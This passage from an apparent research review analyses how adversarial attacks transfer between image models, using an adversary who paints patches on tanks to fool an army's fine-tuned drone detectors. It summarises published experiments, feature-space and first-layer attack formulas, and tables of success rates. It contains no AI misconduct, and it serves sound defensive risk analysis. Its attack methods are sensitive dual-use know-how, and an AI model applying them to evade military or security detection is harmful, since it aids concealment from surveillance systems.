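An attacker does not need to find the single best direction. Suppose that in the linear example the surrogate's margin is also 2 and its weights also have length 1, but the attacker can make a change of length up to 10. Any direction whose cosine with the attack on w is at least 0.2 will then fool the surrogate. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that up to 1/0.2² = 25 such directions can exist at right angles to one another. The more directions work against each model, the more likely it is that some work against both.

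They counted these directions in networks that classify handwritten digits. For one pair of simple networks, an average of about 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the design behind most YOLO backbones, the figures were 15 and 2.

They also measured how far an image had to move before each model changed its answer. In an adversarial direction, the average distance for the surrogate was 1.64, and the two models' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. An attacker who moves an image somewhat past the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the target's as well. In the linear example, a change of 2.0 works only if the models are perfectly aligned, while a change of 6.7 works for any cosine of 0.3 or more. The larger change is more visible, but this matters less for a patch, whose colours are unrestricted.

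For some tasks the attacker hardly needs a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average pictures of a 3 and a 7, and used it to push each digit towards the other class. This cut a simple neural network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

But attacks do not always transfer. The same group added two pixels to each digit, with the same sign on 7s and opposite signs on 3s. A linear model can't use this clue, but a slightly more complex model relies on it. Both models were accurate and easy to attack, but attacks on one did not fool the other because the models had learned different things from the same pictures.

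Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. All the attacks below were computed on a ResNet-50. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network and ViT is a transformer:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | On VGG-16 | On ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
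| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Taking ten careful steps instead of one doubled the attack's success on the surrogate but reduced it on every other model, because the attack had overfitted to the surrogate. MEF looks for a change that still works when it is slightly altered, and OPS computes its steps over many randomly varied versions of the problem. The success of both methods supports Demontis and colleagues' idea that attacks fail to transfer when they depend on small bumps in one model's loss.

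The highest reported transfer rates are probably too optimistic for an attack on an unknown system. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the usual test, which uses an undefended ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, can overestimate transfer. Under other protocols, attacks succeeded substantially less often on the targets, even when they still worked on the surrogate.

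### Why common starting weights should help the attacker

Suppose the army starts from public weights w, and fine-tuning adds a vector a at right angles to w, giving v = w + a. The cosine between w and v is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the length of a divided by the length of w. If a is three-quarters as long as w, the cosine is still 0.8. It falls to 0.3 only when a is more than three times as long as w. Models trained from separate random starts share no such component, so any alignment between them has to come from what they learn.

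Some of the original model should also survive further training. When a linear model learns from an image, its weights move only along the direction of that image. After training on 2,100 images, the model has changed in at most 2,100 of its 150,000 or so directions. In all the others it keeps its starting weights, unless the training method also shrinks every weight. Katzir and Elovici similarly argue that a deep network's starting weights largely decide where the boundary between classes falls where training data are sparse.

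Real fine-tuning may be less convenient for the attacker, because it can weaken the original features as well as add new ones, and in a deep network a small change to an early layer may greatly alter the gradient's direction. Experiments on fine-tuned models are needed to measure how closely the models' gradients still align. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) provides evidence in the attacker's favor, reporting higher transfer between models with the same kind of pretraining.

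### Hiding a tank or turning it into a bus

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer. Suppose a target model gives a picture of a tank scores of 5 for tank, 3 for truck and 2 for bus. The attacker wants it to answer "bus" and computes a change to the picture that achieves this on the surrogate. The two models are only partly aligned, so on the target the tank score falls to 2.5, the bus score rises to 2.8 and the truck score stays at 3. The target now answers "truck", so the attack has succeeded as an untargeted attack but failed as a targeted one.

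To make a classifier label a tank "bus", an attacker has to raise the bus score above every other score, and each comparison depends on a different combination of the target model's weights. If the attacker only wants to remove the label "tank", it is enough to lower that one score far enough. Hiding an object from a detector is similar, because the object's score must fall below the detection threshold and no other label has to replace it. Hiding is somewhat harder than making a classifier err, though, because an attack that changes "tank" to "truck" still leaves a box around the vehicle.

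*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports a large 2017 study in which untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, while targeted ones rarely produced the chosen label on another model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* does describe highly effective targeted transfer attacks, but an adversary who only wants to hide vehicles has the easier task.

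### What if the attacker gets only one attempt?

Katzir and Elovici accept that many attacks transfer on average, but doubt that an attacker can predict whether a particular attack will. They trained 101 copies of the same network on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting weights. One served as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. On average, 36% of untargeted examples fooled a given target, and 23% produced the same wrong label. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the figures were 8% and 2%.

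They then added a second surrogate, again identical except for its random start, and made matching attacks on both. Excluding examples that fooled no target, the two surrogates' attacks had the same result on a given target only 27% of the time. So an attacker who knew the target's design and training data, but not its weights, would learn little from testing an example on one surrogate.

Katzir and Elovici overstate how unpredictable transfer is. Their examples lay very close to the surrogate's boundary by design, so a tiny difference between models could decide the result. Attacks that push examples well past the boundary should transfer more predictably. An attacker could also train 100 copies and keep only the examples that fool nearly all of them, although few examples in these experiments would have passed. The attacker would still need to know roughly what kind of model the target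 is. In the same experiments, success against neural networks was only weakly correlated (0.24) with success against random forests, a quite different kind of model.

Recent work has not made it much easier to predict whether an attack will transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that similar networks tend to share attacks, but not consistently enough across architectures and attack types for reliable prediction. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) treats testing every possible surrogate as infeasible and proposes estimating the risk from a selection of surrogates, some similar to the target and some not. That may help a defender, who has the target model and can compare surrogates with it.

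Mamede and colleagues attacked 60 networks that distinguish real faces from AI-altered ones. With an average surrogate, one attack succeeded 7% of the time and another 20%. When they chose the best surrogate and attack for each image after seeing the results, success rose to 64%, even after excluding surrogates that had the target's backbone or its full training set. The collection usually contained a working attack, but an attacker who didn't query the target would not have known which one it was.

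A high average success rate also leaves the army's adversary at risk of failing against every drone at once. Suppose a patch works on 75% of the detectors the army might plausibly have built. The army has built only one of them and may have installed it in thousands of drones. The adversary's position is then closer to a one-in-four chance of failing against the whole fleet than to a guarantee of fooling three drones in every four.

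How much this uncertainty deters an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. Katzir and Elovici imagine somebody trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low because failure means detection. A tank crew that has to cross open ground anyway loses little beyond the cost of printing if the patch fails, because the drone would have found the tank without it. The exception is if the garish pattern makes a human observer notice the tank. The uncertainty matters much more if the crew would cross open ground only because it trusts the patch.

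## Does fine-tuning carry a public backbone's weaknesses into the new model?

Fine-tuning usually carries a public backbone's weaknesses into a new image classifier. Attacks computed using only the public backbone fool most classifiers whose owners retrained just the head, and often fool those whose owners retrained every weight. Researchers have tested far fewer detectors, but the results suggest that these attacks do less damage to them.

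### Attacking the features instead of the answer

The attacks described so far raise a model's loss on the right answer. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet has no answer for "howitzer", so the army's adversary cannot attack that answer directly. It can attack the features instead. The backbone B turns an image x into a list of numbers B(x), and the attacker looks for a slightly altered image x̃ whose list is as different as possible. Arakelyan and colleagues maximise

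L(x, x̃) = 1 − cos(B(x), B(x̃)), subject to |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions. The loss is 0 if the features keep their direction and 1 if they end up at right angles to where they began. The attacker takes small steps, as in an ordinary attack, but begins from a slightly randomised copy of the image. At the clean image the cosine is already at its maximum, so there is no slope to follow.

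The formula does not include the labels, the head or the army's task. The attack can still fool a model that recognises howitzers, because the head's only input is the features that the backbone learned to extract from everyday photographs. If the attack changes those features enough, the head receives features that match some other object, whichever labels it was trained to assign. After head-only fine-tuning, the army's backbone is identical to the public one, so the attacker can calculate exactly which features the head will receive.

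The attacker cannot calculate what the army's head will do with the altered features. Suppose the backbone reduces each picture to two numbers, and the head answers "tank" if the first is larger and "howitzer" if the second is. A picture of a tank gives (4, 3). An attack that moves the features to (3, 4) has a loss of only 0.04, but the head now answers "howitzer". An attack that moves them to (5, 0) has a loss of 0.2, five times as large, but makes the head more confident in "tank". A real backbone has hundreds of features and a head may have dozens of classes, so a large change can cause an error in many more ways, but the attacker still cannot tell which changes matter.

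### The largest experiment

Arakelyan and colleagues tested 21 public backbones of five architectures, all pretrained on images without labels. They fine-tuned the backbones on CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and two more specialised datasets, one of pet breeds and one of flower species. For some models they trained only a new head of one or three layers, and for others they trained all the weights. This produced 352 classifiers. They attacked each classifier using the others built on the same backbone as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target.

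Attacks through these surrogates were nearly as strong as white-box attacks when the target's owner had retrained only the head. They were much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets, and matching the surrogate's training more closely to the target's made little difference. The attacks were also weaker on the specialised datasets. With a ResNet-50, a typical backbone, success averaged 68% on CIFAR-100 and 49% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44% on pets and 29% on flowers. These rates include images that the target got wrong before the attack, which probably inflates the CIFAR-100 figure, since classifiers make more mistakes when sorting tiny pictures into 100 classes.

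The attack on the backbone alone did better than almost all of the surrogates. On average, it was nearly as strong as a white-box attack, whichever dataset the target used and whether its owner had retrained only the head or the whole model. In a further test, the group trained pairs of models from one ResNet-50, using the same data and settings except for the number of images per training step. An attacker who held one model of the pair did no better against the other than an attacker who held only the public backbone. The army's adversary might therefore gain as much by downloading the right backbone as by stealing the army's training data and settings.

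Arakelyan and colleagues also stress that the backbone attack beat Square, a strong black-box method, but this proves little. Square makes random changes to an image and uses the target's answers to decide which to keep. The researchers allowed it only 10 queries per image, although they say such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000. The army's adversary cannot query the target at all, so the comparison with white-box attacks is more useful.

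### Why the original backbone can be the best surrogate

It seems odd that an attacker could do better by not fine-tuning a surrogate. The linear model of fine-tuning suggests a reason. In that model the target is w + a, where w is the public weights and a, which is r times as long, is what the army's fine-tuning adds. The attacker fine-tunes its own copy on other pictures and gets w + b. If b is as long as a, and at right angles to both w and a, the cosine between the attacker's copy and the target is

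1/(1 + r²),

compared with 1/√(1 + r²) for the untouched public weights. With r = 0.75, the public weights keep a cosine of 0.8 with the target, while the attacker's copy has only 0.64. With r = 2, the figures are 0.45 and 0.2. The attacker's fine-tuning has moved its copy away from the common starting point in a direction that has nothing to do with the army's. It pays off only if the attacker's pictures resemble the army's closely enough for a and b to point in similar directions. At r = 0.75, the cosine between them would have to exceed about 0.44.

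Arakelyan and colleagues' results fit this account but don't establish it, because their two kinds of attack differ in the loss they use as well as in the model. An older experiment keeps the loss the same. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trained a surrogate on 60,000 handwritten digits and attacked classifiers of a second set of digits. The attack changed each pixel in one step, by up to about 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. They counted only digits that the target had read correctly beforehand:

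| How the target is related to the surrogate | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the surrogate | 17.5% |
| Both fine-tuned from a third model | 70.6% |
| Trained separately from random weights | Over 80% |

A model fine-tuned directly from the surrogate is much more vulnerable to attacks computed on the surrogate than a model that only shares an ancestor with it, as the linear model predicts. The one-step attack computed on the original model was more effective than the same attack computed on the target itself. However, the targets were fine-tuned on just 74 images, which may have left the original weights almost unchanged. An army with thousands of labelled frames would probably change them more.

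### Would the attack fool a model trained from random weights?

To show that a weakness is inherited, researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with one that never had the public weights. Otherwise the attack may be exploiting something that any network would learn from the new pictures. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, made this comparison on seven datasets with a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy before and during a weak white-box attack for three of them:

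| Training | Cars | Pets | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 74.5%, then 53.6% | 60.6%, then 40.2% | 95.4%, then 57.3% |
| Pretrained, head only | 41.9%, then 0.1% | 86.5%, then 3.4% | 78.5%, then 0.0% |
| Pretrained, all weights | 81.3%, then 18.6% | 89.8%, then 15.7% | 95.5%, then 1.3% |

Full fine-tuning left the models less fragile than head-only fine-tuning did, but much more fragile than models trained from random weights. The CIFAR-10 column is the most worrying for an owner with plenty of data, because pretraining raised accuracy on clean pictures by a tenth of a percentage point and lowered accuracy under attack by 56 points.

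These are white-box attacks on each model separately, so they show that pretrained models are fragile, but not that an attacker with only the public copy could exploit this. To test that, the group ran a second experiment, in which they computed a single pattern on the ImageNet model and added it to pictures from the other datasets. The pattern greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected those trained from random weights. It must therefore have exploited something the fine-tuned models inherited from the public weights.

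Zhang, Song and colleagues seem to contradict part of this. In their digit experiments, fine-tuned models resisted white-box attacks better than models trained from random weights. In one task, accuracy under attack was 51% without pretraining and 85% with it. But the new tasks had at most a few thousand training images, and often only 600, so the models trained from random weights may simply have been poor. The original and new tasks were also very similar, since most of the experiments went from one set of digits to another. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that pretrained models became more fragile as the new pictures became less like ImageNet, and that models fine-tuned on the least similar pictures lost nearly all their accuracy. Whether pretraining makes a model more fragile overall evidently depends on the data. The two groups agree that attacks from the original model work much better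 on models fine-tuned from it than on unrelated models, which is the point that matters to the army's adversary.

The link between unfamiliar images and fragility is a concern for thermal cameras, whose images look very different from ImageNet's. But when Arakelyan and colleagues attacked models through surrogates, the attacks worked less well on specialised datasets. The two results are compatible because they involve different attackers. A model may be easy to fool for someone who has its weights, even if fine-tuning has moved it too far from the public copy for an outsider to find a pattern that fools it.

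### How much must the attacker know about the task?

A retest in 2026 gave the feature attack a much lower score. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked classifiers that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each classifier had a frozen public backbone and a small trained head, which should be the easiest case for the attacker. The backbones were CLIP, Swin (a transformer that works on small windows of the image) and DINOv2 (a transformer that learned from images without labels). Their success rates count only images that the target had classified correctly:

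| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Feature attack on the right backbone | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Attack with a home-made head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| Best attack from another backbone | About 56% | About 56% | 10% |

The feature attack was only about half as strong as the white-box attack, probably for the reason shown in the two-number example. These classifiers have only two possible answers, so moving the features in most directions doesn't change the result. An attack may move the features a long way and still leave the image on the same side of the boundary.

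Musso and colleagues fixed this by training a small head on the public backbone, using real and generated pictures, and then pushing the features across that head's decision boundary. The new attack almost matched the white-box one on all three backbones. With only 100 real and 100 generated pictures from the target's training set, it still succeeded 98.5% of the time against the CLIP classifier. With pictures from a different source and no knowledge of how the target's owner had cropped, blurred or otherwise varied the training images, it succeeded 70% of the time.

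An attacker may therefore need some knowledge of the task when it has few classes, but this knowledge is often easy to get. An adversary that wants to hide its own tanks can photograph them from the air as often as it likes. It can then train a rough classification head to separate tanks from trucks or empty fields without the army's footage.

DINOv2 was unusually resistant in these results. Even the white-box attack failed on 38% of images, and attacks computed on CLIP or Swin succeeded against it only 8 to 10% of the time. Attacks in the other direction, from DINOv2 to CLIP and Swin, worked about 30% of the time. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training gives it smoother features, which leave an attacker fewer steep gradients to follow. The attack may also have been too weak, since it took only 14 steps and undefended networks rarely survive a well-tuned white-box attack on so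 many images. In either case, backbones clearly differ in how much weakness they pass on, and an average over many of them may be a poor guide to the one an army has chosen.

The attacker can also choose the wrong answer without knowing the list of possible answers. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, pick a picture of the object they want the model to report, then change each input so that its features match those of the chosen picture:

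minimise ‖B(x + δ) − B(x_t)‖, where x_t is the chosen picture and δ is a small change.

If the target image x_t shows a bus and the altered tank image's features match it closely enough, any head that recognises the bus will also label the tank a bus. Against classifiers with frozen backbones, the attack produced the chosen label at average rates of 61% to 100%, depending on the datasets. Targeted attacks seldom transfer between unrelated models, so a shared backbone makes them much more likely to succeed.

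Lei and colleagues then let the backbone's weights change during fine-tuning. Average attack success was still between 84% and 100% for six backbones. They explain that fine-tuning changes a well-trained backbone little because its weights have nearly converged. But their choice of datasets made small changes especially likely. They pretrained the backbones on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on STL10, another set of small photographs that shares nine of its ten classes, including aeroplanes and trucks. Fine-tuning would probably change a backbone more if the detector had to find howitzers in thermal video.

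### Which layers keep the weakness?

Fine-tuning does not change all of a network equally. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how far each layer's weights had moved in three fine-tuned backbones and found that the early layers, whose simple features suit almost any photograph, had moved least. They therefore aimed their attack at the first layer. It looks for one pattern δ that makes that layer's outputs as large as possible, averaged over many ImageNet photographs:

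maximise the average of ‖B₁(x + δ)‖² over images x, with every pixel change at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1,

where B₁ is the output of the first layer. The useful signals then drown among strong false ones. The attacker computes δ once and adds it unchanged to every picture.

Ban and Dong fully fine-tuned each backbone on ten datasets. With the best version of their pattern, the average error rate was 72% for a ResNet-101, 78% for a ResNet-50 and 95% for a transformer. The rates varied widely between datasets: on the ResNet-101, the pattern caused errors on 95% of pet pictures, but only 15% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 11% of house numbers. An adversary attacking an army's model would not know in advance whether the error rate on the army's one task would be closer to the rate for pets or for house numbers.

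They also found that the attack that works best on the public model may be a poor choice against its descendants:

| Attack computed on the ResNet-101 | Errors on ImageNet | Average errors after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the final answer | 88% | 44% |
| Aimed at the first layer | 37% | 67% |

An adversary that tests its patterns only on the public model would therefore pick the wrong one. The attack aimed at the final output exploits the boundaries between ImageNet's classes, which fine-tuning replaces. The first-layer attack does less damage to the public model but keeps working after fine-tuning.

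Longer training did not remove the weakness when Ban and Dong fine-tuned a model on STL10. After five passes through the data, the model's accuracy with the pattern present was 55%. By the end of training, its accuracy on clean pictures had risen by 1.6 points, but its accuracy with the pattern had dropped to 29%. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that more fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce an inherited weakness.

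*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the most vulnerable layers of a twelve-layer transformer depended on how it was pretrained. These were layers 1 to 3 in a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images (MAE), 7 to 9 in one trained by comparing images without labels (DINO), and 11 and 12 in one trained with labels (AugReg). The paper's attack first tries to change the direction of the features in layer 1. If these remain too similar to the originals, it tests the deeper layers, selects the four that changed most and attacks those together. The attacker can do all of this on the public model.

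They compared this attack with Ban and Dong's on ten datasets, after full fine-tuning:

| Pretraining method | One pattern for all images | Attack tailored to each image |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 95% | 95% |
| AugReg | 34% | 96% |
| DINO | 23% | 88% |

The figures are error rates, so they include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Ban and Dong's 95% depends on their choice of an MAE network, while the tailored attack averaged 93% across all three. It did slightly better, at 95%, against models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. On a smaller group of datasets, average success fell from 93% for the smallest transformer to 75% for the largest.

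Zheng and colleagues' results are the best evidence that full fine-tuning leaves inherited weaknesses in place. But their attack requires the exact image that the target will see, which an adversary with a painted pattern does not have, so the middle column is closer to that adversary's situation. Lei and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced changes tailored to each image with a single fixed change. Average success in producing the attacker's chosen answer fell from almost 100% to 35%, 76% and 9% on three datasets.

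### Aerial pictures

The closest published test to military imagery uses civilian aerial photographs. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) took four ImageNet backbones and retrained only their last layers to classify aerial scenes from two datasets, UCM (21 classes) and AID (30 classes). The classes include harbours, runways, airports and storage tanks. The attack selects 12 of the backbone's features and looks for a pattern that raises each one to about ten standard deviations above its usual value. The group computed the patterns on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without using any aerial pictures.

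The patterns reduced average accuracy by 76 percentage points on UCM and 80 on AID. One ResNet-50's accuracy on AID fell from 90% to 7%. A fixed pattern can therefore be very effective against a model with a frozen backbone, even if the attacker has never seen the kind of image the model classifies. The patterns changed pixels by up to 16 levels out of 255, more than in most of the other experiments.

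Bai and colleagues also tested their patterns on classifiers with different backbones, and accuracy still fell by an average of 48 points on UCM and 60 on AID. Most of the damage therefore did not depend on having the target backbone's weights, although all of these backbones were trained on ImageNet and may have learned similar cues. An army that trained its own backbone on ImageNet instead of downloading one would avoid only part of the damage.

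*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports less transfer in a harder task, where a model compares two images of the same ground and marks what has changed. Attacks usually lost most of their effect when used against a different model. Two of the models had the same type of backbone, a transformer called PVTv2-B2, and attacks made on either one transferred more strongly to the other than to most unrelated models. The study presents this only as an association, because it did not measure how similar the models' features or gradients were.

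### From classifiers to military detectors

A few experiments include detectors. Zheng and colleagues attacked ViTDet, a detector with a transformer backbone, after its developers had fine-tuned it on COCO. They computed the attack on the original MAE backbone and applied it to a 448-by-448-pixel region in the corner of each image. The detector's mean average precision fell from 0.515 to 0.356 on the stricter measure and from 0.721 to 0.539 at the 0.5 overlap threshold. This is a serious loss, but the detector kept more than two-thirds of its score, while the same method made fully fine-tuned classifiers wrong more than nine times in ten. On a related task, labelling every pixel of a scene, the attack cut the standard score from 0.48 to 0.16, so models that locate objects are not generally resistant.

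The comparison with classifiers is not quite fair, since the attack covered only part of each image. Detectors are also likely to differ because they give many answers per image, while a classifier gives one. A single wrong answer makes an attack on a classifier a complete success, but an attack that spoils half of a detector's answers leaves the rest intact. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) suggests that attacks on detectors should also target a different part of the backbone. It found that changing a backbone's final features did the most damage to classification, while tasks that depend on fine detail suffered more from attacks on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates one part of an image to another. The simple cosine attack may therefore understate the damage a specialist could do to a detector.

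*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) tested another kind of detector, which finds whatever object a user names, and concludes that such models can inherit weaknesses from the open foundation models they are built on. In one example, most of the attacked models detected a person who was not there. For some targets, attacks made with a surrogate that had a different backbone did more harm than attacks made with one that had the matching backbone. This is further evidence that shared weights help an attacker but are not essential.

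No one appears to have published a test of a backbone-only attack on a detector fine-tuned for military targets or thermal images. An attack on the army's YOLO would differ from these experiments in several ways. The model's public weights come from training a whole detector on COCO, while most of the experiments used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, often without labels. Its developers would probably retrain many or all of the layers on views and objects that are rare in public photographs. The adversary would also have to use a patch on the vehicle, while nearly all the attacks above slightly change every pixel in the image.

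Some of these differences favour the adversary. If the army's engineers freeze the first ten layers, as Gandhi and Gandhi did with their fruit detector, the adversary knows those layers exactly. Ban and Dong would expect the same layers to change least even under full fine-tuning. A patch can also change the pixels beneath it by far more than 16 levels.

But a patch is poorly suited to attacking early layers. In a convolutional network such as YOLO's, each first-layer feature depends on a few neighbouring pixels. A pattern over the whole image can overwhelm that layer's features everywhere, while a patch on a tank's roof can overwhelm only those on and around the patch. The first layer would still register the tracks, the gun barrel and the shadow. To hide the whole tank, the patch has to influence deeper layers, which combine information from a wider area and which fine-tuning tends to change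 most. The high success rates against fully fine-tuned classifiers therefore probably overstate what a patch could do by the same method.

An army could measure how much of the risk comes from the public weights by fine-tuning one detector from them and training another of the same design from random weights, both on the same military images. It would then compute patches on the public model and test them on both detectors, with plain grey squares as a control. If the patches hid vehicles from the fine-tuned detector much more often than from the other, the difference would come from the public weights. If they worked equally well on both, replacing those weights would not help.

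## How much must an attacker know about the target, and which shared part matters most?

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker has the same backbone the target was built on. The army's adversary may have to guess the backbone, and it will know little about the training images. Estimates of how much this ignorance weakens an attack differ widely. In a small test by RAND, an American policy research organisation, an attacker who knew nothing about the target did almost as much damage as one who had its weights. In a much larger study from 2026, attacks lost most of their effectiveness when transferred to another model.

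### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an enemy trying to fool an American image classifier. The classifier was a small convolutional network that labelled CIFAR-10's tiny photographs with 73% accuracy. An enemy without the weights had to train a surrogate. If it did not know the architecture it guessed wrong, and if it did not have the training images it collected its own. It then changed every pixel of 10,000 new images in a single step:

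| What the attacker knows | Accuracy left | Points lost | Attack success rate (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 | 89% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 | 86% |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 | 79% |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 | 78% |
| Neither | 18% | 55 | 75% |

The last column is the points lost divided by the original 73%. It is a minimum because the attack may have accidentally corrected some of the network's mistakes.

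The attacker who knew nothing about the target was 85% as effective as the white-box attacker. If the same were true of military detectors, secrecy would offer almost no protection, because an adversary could reverse three-quarters of a detector's correct answers without knowing its design, images or weights.

There are several reasons to doubt that the result would carry over. The two best-informed attacks had already reduced accuracy to about the 10% expected from guessing, so extra knowledge could hardly have reduced it further. The single-step method also favours an attacker who knows little about the target. Wang and colleagues found that many small steps do more damage to the surrogate than one large step but transfer less well. An attacker with the target's weights does not need the attack to transfer, and so would take the small steps.

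The choice of data matters too. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues suggest that the enemy's surrogate came out very similar to the target because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. When they blurred the surrogate's training images, as if the two sides had different cameras, the attack became only 2 points weaker. But a blurred photograph of a truck is much closer to the original than an everyday COCO photograph is to thermal video of a howitzer. The enemy's guess about the architecture was also only slightly wrong. The report describes the two networks as having 64 and 32 hidden layers, but according to a note, the target had only three layers. If the numbers are actually layer widths, the enemy had guessed the right design at half the size.

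In Katzir and Elovici's test on the same dataset, an attacker who lacked only the target's weights succeeded 36% of the time, compared with at least 86% in RAND's test. Katzir and Elovici's adversarial examples lay just past the surrogate's decision boundary, while RAND's large step probably carried many images well beyond it. How strongly the attacker perturbs an image can evidently matter more than how much the attacker knows about the target.

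RAND advises the Pentagon to prioritize protecting a model's weights and training data, but the experiment gives little reason to protect the data before the architecture. An attacker without the data did 5 points less damage than one who had both, and an attacker without the architecture did 6 points less. A different random start could easily reverse that order. The report calls the advantage from disclosing such details minor and recommends that the Pentagon repeat the test on the models it uses.

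### Sixty detectors

The study of deepfake detectors by Mamede and colleagues is better suited to finding out which shared part matters. They built 60 detectors, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three of the backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers. The pretraining was on either ImageNet or face recognition. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of fake, such as swapped faces or wholly synthetic ones, and the fifth combined them all. They fine-tuned every weight, as an army with plenty of data might.

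They then altered 2,000 fake images, by up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, until a surrogate took them for real photographs, and showed the results to the other 59 detectors. They used two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard test that tries several methods until one changes the surrogate's answer. The other, CW–EOT, minimises

the average of max(m(T(x + δ)) + 1, 0) over small random transformations T,

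where m is how far the surrogate's score lies above its threshold for calling an image fake. The transformations rotate, shift and resize the image slightly and add noise. The loss reaches zero only when the score is at least 1 below the threshold in every version, so the attack keeps pushing after the surrogate has changed its answer.

Both attacks fooled the surrogate almost 100% of the time. Against the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW–EOT 19.52%. Without access to the target's weights, the attacks' success rates fell by 80 to 93 percentage points, compared with at most 10 in RAND's experiment. The higher rate for CW–EOT fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer better when they overshoot the boundary and do not depend on the exact position of every pixel.

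Because the group had built every combination, they could estimate the value of each shared part separately. For the backbone, they took pairs in which the surrogates had the same pretraining and training data as one another, and so did the targets. They subtracted the average success between different backbones from the average between identical ones, and repeated this for every combination of pretraining and data. The table shows the average differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

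| What the surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

Every kind of similarity helped under both attacks, but which kind helped most depended on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone makes two models respond alike to very small changes, while shared data lead them to rely on the same cues. They did not measure the models' gradients, so this explanation remains a guess. A surrogate's resemblance to the target mattered more than its type, and they found no sign that convolutional networks or transformers were better surrogates in general.

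Detectors that share a backbone in this study share its design, but they start from the same weights only if their pretraining also matches. Of the 870 comparisons behind the pretraining figures, 750 are between different backbones, which cannot share weights. The 21-point advantage therefore probably comes largely from learning on the same kind of pictures, and an army that pretrained its own backbone on ImageNet might still give attackers this advantage. The averages do not separate out pairs that share both backbone and pretraining, so they do not measure how well attacks transfer when an adversary has found the exact file the army started from.

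The CW–EOT column seems the most relevant to a painted vehicle. A patch has to work at many sizes and angles and in different light, so an attacker computes it by averaging over such changes, much as CW–EOT does. The attacker may therefore gain more by matching the army's pretraining and training images than by working out which version of YOLO it used. This is an inference from faces to vehicles, and from faint changes across a whole image to a bold pattern on part of it. Each of the 60 detectors was also trained only once, so the study can't show how much the results depend on random starts.

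Arakelyan and colleagues seem to disagree about training data. In their experiments, an attacker with the public backbone gained little from also matching the target's training, but that backbone already gave the attacker the target's exact starting weights. Similar training data may help most when the attacker lacks those weights and has to approximate the target another way.

### Average success and the best attack in hindsight

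Mamede and colleagues reached a much higher success rate of 64.48% by picking the best attack for each picture after seeing the target's outputs. They call this the "strict oracle" because it excludes surrogates that share the target's backbone or full training set. It still allowed 60 attempts per picture for most targets and 80 for those trained on all four kinds of fake.

With so many attempts, even a weak attack will look strong. If each of 60 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because some pictures are easier to attack than others.

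The paper describes the figure as an upper bound, not as the expected result without feedback from the target. A vehicle carries one pattern at a time, and its crew doesn't see the drone's output. An adversary could learn something from which of its marked vehicles survived, but each trial would put a vehicle at risk. The adversary would also seldom know whether the patch or something else, such as the weather, caused a miss.

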